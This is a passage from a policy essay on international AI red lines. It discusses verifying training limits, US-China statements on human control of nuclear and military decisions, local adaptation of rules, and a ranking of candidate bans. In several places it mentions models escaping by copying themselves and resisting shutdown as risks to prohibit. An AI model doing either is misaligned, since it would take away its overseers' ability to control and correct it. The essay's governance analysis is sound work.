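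The standard for verification also has to be high, because the violator may be a government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises readers to imagine the most advanced state actors trying to get around each check. It aims to make violations vastly more expensive, for instance by making a forbidden training run take over 100 times as long. It leaves aside what should happen to a state that is caught.

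These methods suit a limit on training better than a ban on copying. Training a frontier model occupies a large data centre for weeks or months, while a copy could escape in hours. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also proposes checks only on large-scale development and deployment, which would leave out the small models in cases 5, 6 and 7. States that signed a broad ban might therefore be able to check compliance with only part of it.

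### The nuclear statement of November 2024

The United States and China have already stated one red line on AI. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made this statement before (the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024)). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed the point. The two governments signed no text, so the red line rests on their accounts of the meeting.

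The statement refers to the "decision" but does not mention early warning, targeting or communications. If an AI system reads satellite data, reports incoming missiles and tells a president to strike back within six minutes, and the president gives the order, a human has made the decision, even though all of the president's information came from a machine. On other military uses of AI, the two leaders asked only for development in a "prudent and responsible manner".

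Many experts worry about this gap. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* explains that false or corrupted data could lead to hasty launch decisions. AI could also create danger without being delegated any decision. In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network. One government could then have minutes to judge whether the other had attacked (AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026)).

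*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, suggested building on the statement with an official dialogue about military AI. A harder test came in December 2025, when the UN General Assembly passed a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear "command, control and communications systems", including those that use AI (United Nations). The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States voted against the resolution, and China, India and Pakistan abstained (RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*).

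Both governments had accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither voted to extend it to the systems that inform and transmit that decision. The votes are weak evidence of their views on human control, however, because the resolution also called the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and nuclear powers may have disliked that more. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an Indian commentary, describes the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as one limit on what the resolution can achieve.

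In September 2026 Xi told Trump at the White House that AI "must be kept under human control" and should be people-centered and "for good" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026)). This echoes the 2024 line, as Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, but it is broader and vaguer. Lonergan also notes that the incident channel and dialogue the two governments agreed on that month have no enforcement or verification. She compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, which were voluntary steps to prevent misunderstanding.

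After the presidents met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a wider agreement. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI must not act on its own in "major military actions" (Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). These rules differ, since a single drone strike is a military decision but perhaps not a major action. Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), mentions Xi's general call for human control but not military decisions. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

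On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps for managing them, and AI is not among the points listed in the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

The 2024 line was easy to accept, because neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make the launch decision. It has still been useful. A different American administration now describes a similar commitment, which suggests that the idea did not depend on Biden. But two years later, the governments have announced neither a joint definition of human control nor a way to check it.

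### Domestic owners or an empty rule

Localization can make a rule last longer by making domestic institutions responsible for it. TC260 published its latest warnings about loss of control on the day China's foreign ministry attacked Amodei's essay. The diplomatic quarrel did not stop that work, because a Chinese committee was doing it for Chinese regulators. Sheehan similarly expects safety work to fail if a government does it as a "half-hearted concession" to another country, so he opposes trading it for looser export controls on chips. Under such a trade, China could stop complying if it stopped receiving the chips.

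The opposing argument is that the local body in charge of a red line can change what it prohibits. The CAC oversees both political content and loss of control, and it might decide that a chatbot giving a forbidden answer is out of control. Reports to a shared incident channel would then mix escaped agents with chatbots that joke about officials. Cooperative security, Acharya's own example of success, also changed, winning acceptance in Southeast Asia after its supporters had dropped legal obligations and inspections. A forum for discussion can work without those, but a ban between rivals needs them because each will want to know whether the others are complying.

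The second argument is stronger for some parts of a rule than for others. Governments can choose their own reasons, regulators and penalties without changing what they forbid. But they alter the ban itself if they change which systems it covers, when it applies or what it exempts, and those were the changes that reduced the overlap to one case in eight.

Governments could test whether adapting a red line locally had changed what it prohibits. Regulators in Washington, Beijing and New Delhi could each judge the same fifty cases, including some not discussed during the negotiations. If their verdicts matched, local adaptation would have done little to weaken the rule. Any disagreement would show which clause needed more work.

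### Which red lines survive translation

A red line is most likely to work across countries if its wording describes the same physical event everywhere, no government wants an exception for itself, and outsiders can test for a breach. This ranking is a judgement based on those conditions.

| Candidate red line | Shared meaning | Governments wanting exceptions | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
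| 1. Helping people make biological weapons | Strong | None openly | Possible, though the test questions are sensitive |
| 2. Making the decision to launch nuclear weapons | Strong for the decision, weak for the systems behind it | Few openly for the decision | Very hard, because command systems are secret |
| 3. Copying itself or resisting shutdown | Good once drafters agree on cases | Some, for research | Possible for a given model |
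| 4. Carrying out serious cyberattacks | Good for the damage, poor for the skill | Many, for spying and war | Possible, but defenders need the same skill |
| 5. Mass surveillance and social scoring | Weak | Many, for policing | Hard without access to state records |
| 6. Political manipulation | Very weak | Many, for their own messages | Hard without agreement on what counts as honest persuasion |

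Biological weapons come first partly because the United States, China and India already accept a norm against them. All three belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned such weapons since 1975, so drafters could attach the AI rule to that existing duty. Shanghai AI Laboratory, DeepSeek and G42 have also included the danger of biological weapons in their tests or policies. An engineered virus would threaten people under every kind of government, so officials can see why a model should not help make one without settling arguments about democracy or sovereignty.

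The details would still be difficult, because the convention has no inspection system and vaccine researchers need some of the same knowledge as weapon-makers. Governments would have to agree on when an explanation counts as help with making a weapon. They might test whether a model lets untrained people complete a step they could not complete with a textbook, and repeat the test in Chinese, Hindi and other languages. Further experiments could narrow this technical dispute.

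Experiments would not settle a dispute over political manipulation. If an American chatbot told people in China that Taiwan is an independent country, a Chinese official could call this interference in internal affairs, which China's 2023 Initiative opposes, while an American official would call it free speech. If a Chinese chatbot refused to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, the American official might call the refusal manipulation, and the Chinese official might call it compliance with the law. Both governments could sign a ban on political manipulation and still accuse each other of breaking it.

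Drafters of a global red line might do better to ban a narrower act, such as using AI to fake a recording in which an election official announces the wrong polling date. The recording is false whatever anyone thinks of the candidates, so American, Chinese and Indian drafters could all agree to forbid it. They would still have to decide whether the ban applied to their own intelligence services.
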